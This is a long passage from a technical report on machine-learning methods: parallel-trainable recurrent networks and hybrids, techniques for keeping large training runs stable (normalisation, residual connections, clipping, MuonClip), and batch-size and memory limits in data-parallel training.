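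Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, observed that the LSTM's cell-state update already has this form, with a_t = f_t and b_t = i_t ⊙ c̃_t. The only obstacle to training with a parallel scan is that the gates and the candidate depend on h_(t-1), so Feng and colleagues computed them from x_t alone. Their minimal LSTM also drops the output gate and the functions that limit the range of the state. When the hidden state and the input are the same size, the minimal LSTM has 38 per cent of the original's parameters. It performed well on a range of tasks, but its gates no longer depend on earlier tokens. Stacking layers partly restores this dependence, because the upper layers receive states that summarise those tokens.

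Albert Gu and Tri Dao used the same idea in *Mamba* (2023). Mamba is a state-space model, a type of network with a linear recurrence, and the current token determines how much of the state it keeps. They trained models on the Pile with the same dimensions as GPT-3's smaller versions, and described Mamba as the first attention-free model to match a strong modern transformer recipe in scaling tests. They lacked some results on passages of 8,000 tokens for two earlier recurrent designs, RWKV and RetNet, because these had no efficient software and the runs needed too much memory or computation. Evidently, a parallel algorithm is not enough to make a design usable without efficient software.

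*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. The xLSTM is a descendant of the LSTM with a larger memory and gates that permit parallel training. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 Llama 2-type transformers, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget. Unlike most scaling studies, they counted the FLOPs of attention in full, which matters at their standard context length of 8,192 tokens. By the n/(12d) rule, attention at that length adds 17 per cent to the compute of a transformer with a width of 4,096, and 67 per cent at a width of 1,024.

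The compute that transformers use to compare tokens seems to explain much of the xLSTM's lead. For a given amount of compute, the best xLSTM has more parameters than the best transformer, but compute-optimal xLSTMs and transformers of the same size have about the same loss. The xLSTM uses less compute to compare tokens, which leaves more for a larger network. When Beck and colleagues lengthened the passages from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best size for a transformer fell sharply, while the best size for an xLSTM hardly changed.

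Beck and colleagues also measured how fast the finished models run, but they judged quality only by loss, not by performance on tasks. Their group includes Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM, so a replication by others would be valuable. Still, the study covers 672 runs over more than four orders of magnitude of compute, which makes it much stronger evidence about large recurrent networks than an extrapolation from tiny LSTMs.

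### Parallel training with the old gates

Mamba, the xLSTM and the minimal LSTM all avoid the sequential bottleneck by making the recurrence linear. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps gates that depend on the previous state. It treats the hidden states of all n tokens as the unknowns in a system of n equations and solves the system with Newton's method. This method starts with a guess for every hidden state and replaces the equations with linear approximations around it. The corrections to the guess then follow a linear recurrence, which a parallel scan can solve. The method repeats these steps with the improved guess until the states stop changing.

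In general, the method may need as many rounds as there are tokens, which would make it useless. But Danieli and colleagues tested variants of the LSTM and its simpler relative, the GRU, and found that three rounds were enough. Training was up to 665 times as fast as when the same network processed the tokens in order.

The parallel version takes more FLOPs than the sequential one because it repeats the calculation and also runs the scans, so its compute-equivalent gain is below 1. However, it is the only version anyone could reasonably use to train a 7-billion-parameter model. It therefore raises usable compute but lowers compute efficiency.

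The table gives the perplexity (lower is better) of Danieli and colleagues' models, which were all trained on passages of 2,048 tokens with about 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Transformer | ParaLSTM | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 17.00 | 18.40 | 16.49 |
| 1.4 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.87 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 | 8.62 |

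Danieli and colleagues' LSTM variant starts behind the transformer and overtakes it as the models grow, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM falls further behind. But Gundlach and colleagues used a single LSTM layer, while Danieli and colleagues replaced the attention in a modern transformer of 24 to 32 layers with their LSTM. They kept the feed-forward layers and added gated shortcut connections and a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, both taken from Mamba. Much of the gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured may therefore come from the rest of the network rather than from attention.

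There are several reasons for caution. In the ParaLSTM, each number in the state depends only on its own previous value and that of its partner in the cell state, and other layers have to mix the numbers. In the original LSTM, every number can affect every other, which would make the parallel scan require far too much computation. A training step took 715 milliseconds for the 7-billion-parameter ParaLSTM and 520 for the transformer. The transformer's loss fell less smoothly than the ParaLSTM's, so better settings might put the transformer back in the lead. All the 7-billion-parameter models scored between 23 and 27 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, so we can learn little about their abilities from the experiment.

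### Why recent models keep some attention

A low average loss can hide a specific weakness. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to look up one bit in a list read earlier. The transformer was almost always right. A linear recurrent network was right 83 per cent of the time with 64 bits and 68 per cent with 128, where guessing gives 50, because its fixed-size state cannot hold an ever longer list. On a second task, tracking a variable through a long series of changes, the recurrent network was almost perfect and the transformer did badly.

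A hybrid model uses recurrence in most of its layers and attention in the rest. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5, Moonshot's Kimi Linear and Nvidia's Nemotron-H are all hybrids. Merrill and colleagues built theirs from Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, by replacing three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. This recurrent layer stores key-value pairs in a fixed-size matrix and partly erases a key's old value before adding a new one. The hybrid and Olmo 3 train at about the same speed. The hybrid's full run of 6 trillion tokens took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, close to GPT-3's total.

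The hybrid reached the transformer's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. It reached the same MMLU score with 49 per cent fewer, a gain of almost 2. The layers it replaced used sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the last 4,096 tokens, so the result does not show that recurrent layers beat full attention.

Merrill and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and found statistically indistinguishable exponents. With a shared exponent of 0.22, the constant for the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. If the other constants are equal, the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens to reach the same loss at any scale. They project that the hybrid's token saving grows from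 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion, but this projection relies on exponents that they could not tell apart. At 10^22 FLOPs, the hybrid's predicted loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference includes zero.

The purely recurrent model did best at small sizes but fell behind the hybrid at larger ones, so some attention still appears useful. Theory supports this for at least one task, in which a model has to apply a series of functions one after another. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) finds that on this task, even exponentially many linear-attention layers, which also have a fixed-size state, add little to a few layers of full attention. According to *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), converting a trained transformer into a hybrid may make it worse if the wrong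 layers lose their full attention.

### Attention or parallel training

Parallel training looks like the more important of the two changes. Attention had existed for years without making LSTMs easy to scale, and several networks that train in parallel without attention have now matched or beaten transformers in loss. There is no comparable evidence for large models that have to process their training text sequentially. Attention still helps, mainly with exact recall from long passages, and results from the hybrids suggest that using it in a quarter of the layers is enough to get most of that benefit.

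Developers might have been able to scale recurrent networks without the transformer, because the main techniques were available. Computer scientists described the parallel scan in the 1980s, and researchers were training recurrent networks with linear gates in parallel by 2017, the year the transformer appeared. Yet no such network matched a strong transformer until 2023. Most of the effort in those six years went into transformers, so the delay may have been due more to researchers' choice of what to work on than to the difficulty of the problem.

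The modern recurrent networks also use the transformer's arrangement of layers, along with training settings and low-level software that developers worked out for large transformers. Without transformers, researchers building recurrent networks would have had to develop substitutes for all of these, and nobody knows how long that would have taken.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer had a 77-fold advantage over a particular old LSTM for 2017 budgets. Against today's best recurrent networks, its advantage in loss per FLOP is small or even negative. The old LSTM's main weakness was that it could not keep thousands of chips busy, which supports Patel and Han's view of model research in this case.

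## Keeping deep networks and long runs stable

Developers have raised training compute partly by adding layers, but in a deep network the gradient can become too small or too large to be useful by the time it reaches the early layers. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, and each layer multiplies the gradient. If each layer shrinks it by 10 per cent, about 0.00003 of it remains after 100 layers, and the early layers learn almost nothing. If each layer enlarges it by 10 per cent, it grows almost 14,000-fold, and the next update moves the parameters much too far. Researchers call these failures vanishing and exploding gradients.

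| Factor per layer | After 10 layers | After 34 layers | After 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.028 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 1.10 | 2.6 | 26 | 13,800 |

### Starting weights and normalisation

Developers fill a new network with random weights, and the spread of these weights determines the factor by which each layer scales the numbers passing through it in the first training steps. If a layer has m inputs of typical size 1 and its weights have a standard deviation of s, each output is a sum of m random terms and has a typical size of s√m. Setting s to 1/√m, which is 0.031 for 1,024 inputs, therefore keeps the numbers the same typical size from layer to layer. With s = 0.05, they would grow 1.6-fold per layer and more than 10^20-fold over 100 layers. Some activation functions set negative numbers to zero, which removes about half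 of the signal's variance, so networks that use them need weights √2 times as large.

Training soon changes the weights, so good starting values are not enough. Normalisation layers rescale the numbers again and again throughout the network. Most recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides each number in a token's list by the root mean square of the whole list:

y_j = x_j / √((x_1² + … + x_d²)/d).

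Normalisation rescales a list of numbers so that their typical size is 1 whatever the size of the input, so growth in one layer cannot compound in the next. In a list of d numbers, a single number can still reach √d if all the others are close to zero. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a variant that splits the list into groups and normalises each separately. In the 7-billion-parameter model, using four groups of 1,024 numbers lowers the maximum size of a single number from 64 to 32. The K2 team credits this change with much better stability, but the 7B model needed far more rollbacks to earlier points in training than the 0.9B model, which does not use groups.

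### Residual connections

A deep network can learn poorly even when its gradients are healthy. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks with 18 and 34 layers on 1.28 million photographs. The 34-layer network had a higher training error from start to finish, although it could have matched or beaten the 18-layer network. For example, 18 of its layers could have copied the smaller network while the rest passed their inputs on unchanged. Training three times as long did not solve the problem.

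Kaiming He and colleagues doubt that vanishing gradients were the cause, because their networks used batch normalisation and the gradients they measured were a healthy size. They suspect that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but did not establish why.

Their remedy was to add a layer group's input to its output:

y = F(x) + x.

The layers can now pass x on unchanged by making F zero, which is easier to learn than an exact copy. Adding x also helps the gradient, because each group's factor becomes 1 plus the slope of F, which stays close to 1 when F changes little. These residual connections add no parameters and almost no computation.

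| Layers | Relative compute per image | Error, plain network | Error, residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 2 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the residual connections made almost no difference to the final error, although the residual network learned faster at first. Going to 34 layers doubled the compute per image, which increased the plain network's error but reduced the residual network's. At each depth, the two networks had the same size, data and training settings, so this comparison comes close to measuring usable compute directly. Kaiming He and colleagues then trained a 152-layer residual network, which used over six times the compute of the 18-layer one and reduced the error to 21.43 per cent.

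On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, a plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60 per cent, while the residual version reached 6.43 per cent. Kaiming He and colleagues also trained a residual network with 1,202 layers without difficulty, but its test error rose to 7.93 per cent, probably because it had memorised the small dataset.

### Normalisation placement and warm-up

The original transformer has residual connections around each attention and feed-forward layer, and normalises after the addition. GPT-2 and most later models normalise the layer's input instead:

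original: x_(l+1) = Norm(x_l + F(x_l))

later: x_(l+1) = x_l + F(Norm(x_l)).

In the original order, the gradient has to pass through every normalisation step, whereas the later order gives it a path of pure additions from the last layer to the first. In 2020, Ruibin Xiong and colleagues found that the original order produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, so a full-sized learning rate makes training unstable. With the later order, they could train without warm-up, the usual precaution of starting the learning rate near zero and raising it over the first few hundred or thousand steps.

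A model with one parameter w shows why a high learning rate can make training diverge. If the loss is ½hw², where h is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. When ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it than it started. At ηh = 2.1, the distance from the minimum grows by 10 per cent per step, or 117-fold in 50 steps. In real networks, the curvature differs by direction and changes during training. Warm-up gives the parameters time to move to a flatter region before the learning rate peaks.

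Most developers still use warm-up with the later order. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* that a longer warm-up helped their larger models most. The K2 team raised the learning rate over 4,500 steps when training their flagship, which has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token.

### Clipping and the optimiser's memory

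Gradient clipping limits the damage from a single bad batch. If the length of the whole gradient exceeds a threshold, usually 1, the software scales it down to the threshold. For the K2-Horizon flagship model, this happened on 1.5 per cent of steps in the first phase of pretraining and 0.5 per cent in the second.

Clipping does not fully control the size of an update, because optimisers like AdamW divide each gradient by its own recent size. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. If the gradient jumps tenfold and stays there, the first average catches up quickly, because it typically keeps only 90 per cent of its old value at each step. If the average of squares keeps 99.9 per cent, it lags far behind and updates grow to 5.2 times their usual size, compared with 1.1 times if it keeps 95 per cent.

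*COPUS* (2026) attributes to this lag the loss spikes that appeared whenever the batch size and learning rate increased. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that MIST, a family of chemistry models, had spikes from which the loss never recovered. The spikes stopped after the developers moved the normalisation before the layers and shortened the second average's memory. They made both changes at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. A short memory does not always prevent spikes, since all the K2-Horizon models used 95 per cent and still had them.

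### Loss spikes in large runs

PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google published in 2022, had about 20 loss spikes despite gradient clipping. According to *COPUS*, the developers returned each time to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. They also trained on the same data from a different checkpoint and saw no spike. The spikes therefore depended on the combination of that data and a particular state of the model.

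Meta's team had worse trouble with OPT-175B, whose loss diverged and did not recover on its own. *OPT* (2022) reports that they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, choosing one after which the network's activations would shrink instead of growing without bound. They also tried replacing AdamW with plain SGD, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

In the K2-Horizon flagship run, the loss jumped from 0.9 to 18 near step 199,555. The team resumed from step 199,500 ten times, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there or within a few steps. The run got past this point only after the team rolled back to step 196,000. It soon got stuck again, and the team resumed from step 200,500 more than 40 times before going back to step 200,000.

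Skipping data does not always prevent loss spikes. In the experiments of *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), it only delayed them, which suggests that the underlying instability was in the parameters and the optimiser's averages. The K2-Horizon runs support this explanation. The 7B and 32B models saw identical batches at every step, yet the 7B had almost five times as many spikes.

| K2-Horizon run | Spikes per 100,000 steps | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Spikes in the first 40% of the run |
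|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 11 | 0.5 | 91% |
| 3.7B | 21 | 0.1 | 46% |
| 7B | 46 | 3.9 | 43% |
| 32B | 10 | 1.2 | 52% |
| 36B (4B active) | 3 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 375B, first phase | 127 | 13.8 | 49% |
| 375B, second phase | 45 | 4.6 | 62% |

These counts include spikes from training that the team later discarded and count each replay separately, which inflates the flagship's figures. The 32B and 36B models had far fewer spikes than the 7B, so stability did not consistently worsen with size.

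The learning-rate schedule may explain when the spikes occur. The K2 team held the learning rate at its peak throughout pretraining for every model except the 0.9B, whose rate fell gradually. The rate also fell in the team's previous model, and *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the vast majority of that model's spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training. The comparison is between different models, and the team presents the explanation only as a hypothesis.

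Many spikes do no lasting harm. Half of those in the first phase of the flagship's final run lasted four steps or fewer. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model for biology, reports no meaningful difference in held-out loss between checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike. Wide spikes are more dangerous. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on a 300-billion-parameter model, warns that they can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. Its method is to skip the affected update, reuse the data in a later batch, and lower the learning rate if the spike continues.

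Nobody has established what causes the loss spikes in large runs. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) demonstrates one possible mechanism with only two parameters. Training starts where the curvature is too high for the learning rate, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the overshoot carries the parameters to a flatter region where training is stable again. A warning would help even without an explanation, but the K2 team got a signal from the gradient norm only in the last ten steps, when the spike may already have begun.

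### Attention scores that keep growing

Researchers better understand a slower failure, in which attention scores grow too large. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so doubling the weights that produce both quadruples the score. As scores grow, the softmax turns small differences between tokens into a nearly all-or-nothing choice. If two tokens' scores differ by 2, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If they differ by 10, the second weight is 0.00005, and almost no gradient remains to correct a wrong choice.

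Query-key normalisation rescales every query and key before multiplying them. With 128 numbers per head and no learned scales, no attention score can exceed √128, or about 11.3. In practice, the normalisation often includes learned scales that can raise this limit.

Wortsman and colleagues tested whether small models could be used to predict such failures. They trained transformers at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and calculated how far, on average, the final loss was from the loss at the best rate. Without query-key normalisation, larger models failed at lower learning rates. With it, even a model with 1.2 billion parameters could be trained at 0.3.

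All runs whose largest attention score exceeded 10,000 had diverged. From a curve fitted to the smaller models, the researchers predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would cross this value at a learning rate of 0.01 and diverge. They trained that model without query-key normalisation, and it did diverge. In a separate test, they forced the attention scores of a 10-million-parameter model to chosen sizes. The loss worsened at around 1,000, and at 10,000 the model did worse than one that predicts the next token from the current token alone.

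The method also revealed an unexpected problem with AdamW, which adds a tiny constant, usually 10^-8, when it divides by the recent size of the gradient. Gradients shrank as models grew, and at the largest scale they were as small as this constant, which made the updates too small. Lowering the constant to 10^-15 improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model.

The learning rates in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments were often far higher than developers would choose. K2-Horizon's 3.7B model, for example, peaked at 0.0004, one twenty-fifth of the rate at which their 4.8B model diverged. The experiments show that query-key normalisation widens the range of workable settings, but not that a carefully tuned model of that size would fail without it. They also examined slow divergence, not the sudden spikes that interrupted PaLM and K2-Horizon.

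The same study tested z-loss, which PaLM's developers introduced to prevent a similar drift in the model's final outputs. The model converts each output y_i into a probability e^(y_i)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(y_i) over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the outputs from drifting together. Z-loss adds 0.0001 × (log Z)² to the loss, which keeps Z near 1. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the drift in a model with only 2.4 million parameters, and z-loss stopped it. Weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, also worked in their larger models.

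### MuonClip and the training of Kimi K2

Attention scores became a problem again when developers adopted Muon, an optimiser that helps models learn more from the same compute than AdamW does. AdamW's updates to a weight matrix act strongly in only a few directions, while Muon's act equally strongly in all directions. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, suspects that this makes Muon's updates more likely to reinforce directions in which the weights are already large. When Moonshot trained a 53-billion-parameter model with plain Muon, the largest attention scores soon passed 1,000.

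*Kimi K2* (2025) describes the remedy, MuonClip. After each update, the software checks the largest score S in each attention head and, if S exceeds 100, multiplies the head's query and key weights by √(100/S). For a score of 400, this halves both sets of weights and reduces the score to 100. Ordinary query-key normalisation did not suit Kimi K2 because its attention stores keys in compressed form and does not rebuild them in full when it generates text.

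Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOPs, without a loss spike. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7 per cent of attention heads needed clipping at least once, and after that none did. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model, clipping had a negligible effect on the loss even with the threshold lowered to 30. Its compute-equivalent gain there was close to 1, as for a method that only extends the scaling curve.

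In *DriveZero* (2026), a vision model for self-driving cars had loss spikes without clipping and none with it. This is a better comparison than the one between Kimi K2 and the K2-Horizon flagship, which is unrelated despite the name. The K2-Horizon model used AdamW, took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOPs, and needed 40 rollbacks, but it also differed from Kimi K2 in architecture, data and learning-rate schedule. Moonshot does not describe a full-sized run of Kimi K2 without clipping.

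Large attention scores do not always make training fail. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B, a finished and widely used model, in a small group of heads that put nearly all their attention on a single token. Limiting the scores also does not prevent every failure with Muon. In tests on a small GPT-type model in *Musec* (2026), both Muon and MuonClip diverged at the highest learning rate, while a method that limits the strength of the updates did not.

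### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A developer can try dozens of learning rates on a small model but not on a large one, and the best rate changes with model size. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. In a layer with n inputs, each output depends on n weights, and the changes to those weights tend to push the output in the same direction, so it moves by about nη. Doubling the width therefore doubles the effect of the same learning rate.

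The maximal update parametrisation, or muP, compensates by making the learning rate of these layers inversely proportional to their width. If 0.01 is best at a width of 256, a network 8,192 wide uses 0.01/32, or about 0.0003. The full method also changes the starting weights and the scaling of attention scores. In 2022, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used muP to transfer settings from a 40-million-parameter model to a GPT-3-type model with 6.7 billion parameters. The search for these settings took 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining.

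Wortsman and colleagues confirmed that muP keeps the best learning rate stable as models get wider. However, muP did not lower the loss or make training less sensitive to the learning rate, and the models still needed query-key normalisation at high rates.

The K2 team used a simpler rule, based on their own small experiments, that makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the number of active parameters. In their final runs, the learning rate was about 0.00075/√N, with N in billions. Four models between 3.7B and 36B followed almost the same loss curve after the team divided each model's loss by its final value. This suggests that the settings scaled consistently, but not that they were optimal. The rule also did not guarantee stability, since the 7B model followed it and still needed 43 rollbacks.

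Compute-equivalent gain does not count the trial runs that these methods save. The K2 team compared nine learning rates for each setting in some of its small experiments. Doing the same with the flagship model would have taken 1.9 × 10^25 FLOPs, almost as much as training GPT-4.

### Small gains and missing controls

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of these components save little compute in small models. Their effect on large runs is harder to establish. The evidence is strongest for residual connections, because He and colleagues varied only the depth. A similar test of a later component would mean repeating a very large run without it. For Kimi K2, that would take about two million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, with a fair chance of producing a worthless model.

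A failed run might also have worked with other settings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2025 study in which well-chosen settings almost closed the gap between SGD and Adam on transformers, although researchers had long considered SGD unsuitable for them. OPT's brief attempt with SGD is therefore weak evidence of what more tuning could have achieved.

Instabilities increased the compute used to train PaLM, OPT-175B and the K2-Horizon flagship, but all three runs finished. Rollbacks increased the flagship's compute by at most about 36 per cent, not counting the many short restarts. This bound assumes that every rollback was as deep as the deepest in its phase, which would mean about 164,000 discarded steps, compared with 450,000 in the final run. By contrast, training the plain 34-layer network for three times as long did not help.

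Instability may waste more compute outside of rollbacks than in them. A developer who fears divergence may choose a smaller model or a lower learning rate than would otherwise be best, and a count of rollbacks includes neither choice. Companies also have little reason to report the runs they abandoned.

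## Spreading one training run over many chips

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on each of its developers' graphics cards, according to lecture notes from Imperial College London. The developers put half of the neurons on each of two cards and trained the network for five to six days. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a blog summary of the original paper, quotes their description of the scheme, in which the cards exchanged results only in certain layers. The third layer received input from both cards, but each half of the fourth layer received input only from its own card. This reduced traffic between the cards but removed half of the possible connections between the third and fourth layers.

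Developers also add chips to save time, even when the model fits on one.

### Averaging gradients

In data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. If k chips receive equal parts and calculate the gradients g_1 to g_k, the average

g = (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_k)/k

is the gradient for the whole batch. Every chip then makes the same update, so the copies stay identical. The chips calculate the average with an all-reduce, an operation that adds up numbers from all chips and delivers the total to each of them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that each chip has to receive at least 2(k − 1)/k numbers per parameter. This is close to 2 for ten chips and for ten thousand, so the traffic per chip hardly grows with the cluster.

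Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, tested how much using more chips could speed up the training of the image classifier ResNet-50. With 8 chips and batches of 256 images, training took 29 hours. With 256 chips and batches of 8,192 images, it took one hour and reached the same accuracy. Training was 29 times as fast on 32 times as many chips, a scaling efficiency of about 90 per cent. The chips started averaging each layer's gradients as soon as they were ready, while the backward pass continued in earlier layers, so communication added little time.

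A batch 32 times as large means 1/32 as many updates, so each update has to move the parameters further. Goyal and colleagues therefore multiplied the learning rate by the same factor as the batch. k small steps with learning rate η move the parameters by η(g_1 + … + g_k), and one step on the combined batch with learning rate kη moves them equally far, but only if the gradients barely change during the k small steps. The gradients change quickly at the start of training, so Goyal and colleagues warmed up the learning rate over the first five passes through the data.

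Accuracy still fell rapidly beyond about 8,000 images per batch. Later that year, *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (Akiba and Suzuki, 2017) reported a 15-minute run with batches of 32,000 images on 1,024 chips. The run's accuracy, 74.9 per cent, was a little over one point lower than Goyal and colleagues' result. Akiba and Suzuki had changed the warm-up, the learning-rate schedule and the normalisation, so the limit of 8,000 depended partly on the settings.

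### The critical batch size

The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the true gradient G, and its variance falls in inverse proportion to the batch size b. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, calculated how much this noise slows training. Let H be the matrix of curvatures of the loss and Σ the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples. A step with learning rate η changes the expected loss by

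−η|G|² + ½η²(G^T H G + tr(HΣ)/b),

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The first term is the progress, the second is the overshoot due to curvature, and the last is the damage from noise. With the best learning rate, the fall in loss is ΔL_max/(1 + b_crit/b), the formula used earlier for usable compute, and the critical batch size b_crit is tr(HΣ)/(G^T H G).

For a whole run, McCandlish and colleagues get

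(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1.

S is the number of steps and E the number of examples (for a language model, tokens) needed to reach a given loss. S_min is the number of steps with enormous batches, and E_min the number of examples with tiny ones. Because E = bS and b_crit = E_min/S_min, this is the same as

S = S_min × (1 + b_crit/b) and E = E_min × (1 + b/b_crit).

Suppose a language model needs at least 10 trillion tokens and has a critical batch size of 10 million tokens, so that S_min is a million steps. Each step takes 2 seconds, and the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size to keep the step time constant.

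| Batch (million tokens) | Relative number of chips | Steps (million) | Tokens (trillion) | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 255 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 69 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 46 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.5 | 30 | 35 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.1 | 110 | 25 |

With 100 times the chips, training is only ten times as fast and takes ten times the compute. No number of chips could shorten training to less than 23 days unless each step became faster.

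McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, including image recognition and the computer game Dota 2. The theory predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten.

### Batch sizes for language models

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) measured the critical batch size for language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They define it as the batch size at which training takes 20 per cent more steps than perfect scaling would give. On McCandlish and colleagues' curve, this happens at about a fifth of b_crit, so values from the two papers are not directly comparable.

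Critical batch size depends much more on the amount of training text than on the size of the model. When Hanlin Zhang and colleagues kept the text at 3.1 billion tokens, a model ten times as large had a critical batch size only 1.2 times as large. When they increased the text in proportion to the model, the critical batch size was 3 times as large. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) similarly reports that the number of steps needed to reach a given loss depends on the number of training tokens and hardly on the number of parameters.

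*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the critical batch size as 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. That is 1.1 million tokens for a 10-billion-token run and 10 million for a trillion-token run. Because the exponent is below 1, batch size grows more slowly than training data, so a run on 100 times as much text still needs about 11 times as many steps. For Llama 3 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives a batch of 36 million tokens, but this extrapolates far beyond the experiments.

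The penalty for slightly exceeding the limit is small. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens reached almost the same loss with batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million, above the 1.2 million that the law gives, the loss differed by at most 0.004.

The critical batch size also changes during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of two OLMo models from different points in training and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They looked for the largest batch size that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss at smaller ones. This batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both the 1-billion- and the 7-billion-parameter model. A tolerance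 of 0.01 is fairly generous, since on the illustrative scaling curve it corresponds to about 14 per cent of the 1-billion-parameter model's compute.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They trained the smaller model again, doubling the batch size two times as the limit rose, and reached a slightly lower loss than the original run with 43 per cent fewer steps. They also found that McCandlish and colleagues' method of estimating the critical batch size from gradient noise gave values several orders of magnitude too low. That method assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in all directions, and neither assumption holds for language models trained with Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based.

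Better optimisers can raise the limit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, found much larger critical batch sizes with Adam than with SGD. This supports the suspicion that AdamW is worth more than its 1.67-fold compute-equivalent gain, because it lets more chips share a run. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon's token savings over Adam do not shrink as batches grow.

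### The memory of one model

Data parallelism also requires every chip to hold the whole model. In a common arrangement, training with AdamW takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, and 4 for each of the optimiser's two running averages. For Llama 3 405B this adds up to 6,480 gigabytes, the combined memory of 81 H100s, not counting intermediate results.

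At 16 bytes per parameter, an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold at most 5 billion parameters. According to Hoffmann's scaling law, the loss of a model this size approaches about 1.9 as its training text grows without limit. A larger model with the best balance of parameters and text reaches the same loss with about 2 × 10^24 FLOPs, less than a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. Plain data parallelism on H100s therefore could not have produced a model as good as the scaling law allows for GPT-4's compute budget, even with unlimited compute.

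The copies duplicate a lot of data. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) removed this duplication by making each chip responsible for a share of the training state, a technique known as sharding. The table applies sharding to Llama 3 405B on 128 chips, with "optimiser state" meaning the precise copies and the running averages.

| What the chips divide among themselves | Gigabytes per chip |
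|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,480 |
| Optimiser state | 1,658 |
| Optimiser state and gradients | 854 |
| Optimiser state, gradients and parameters | 51 |

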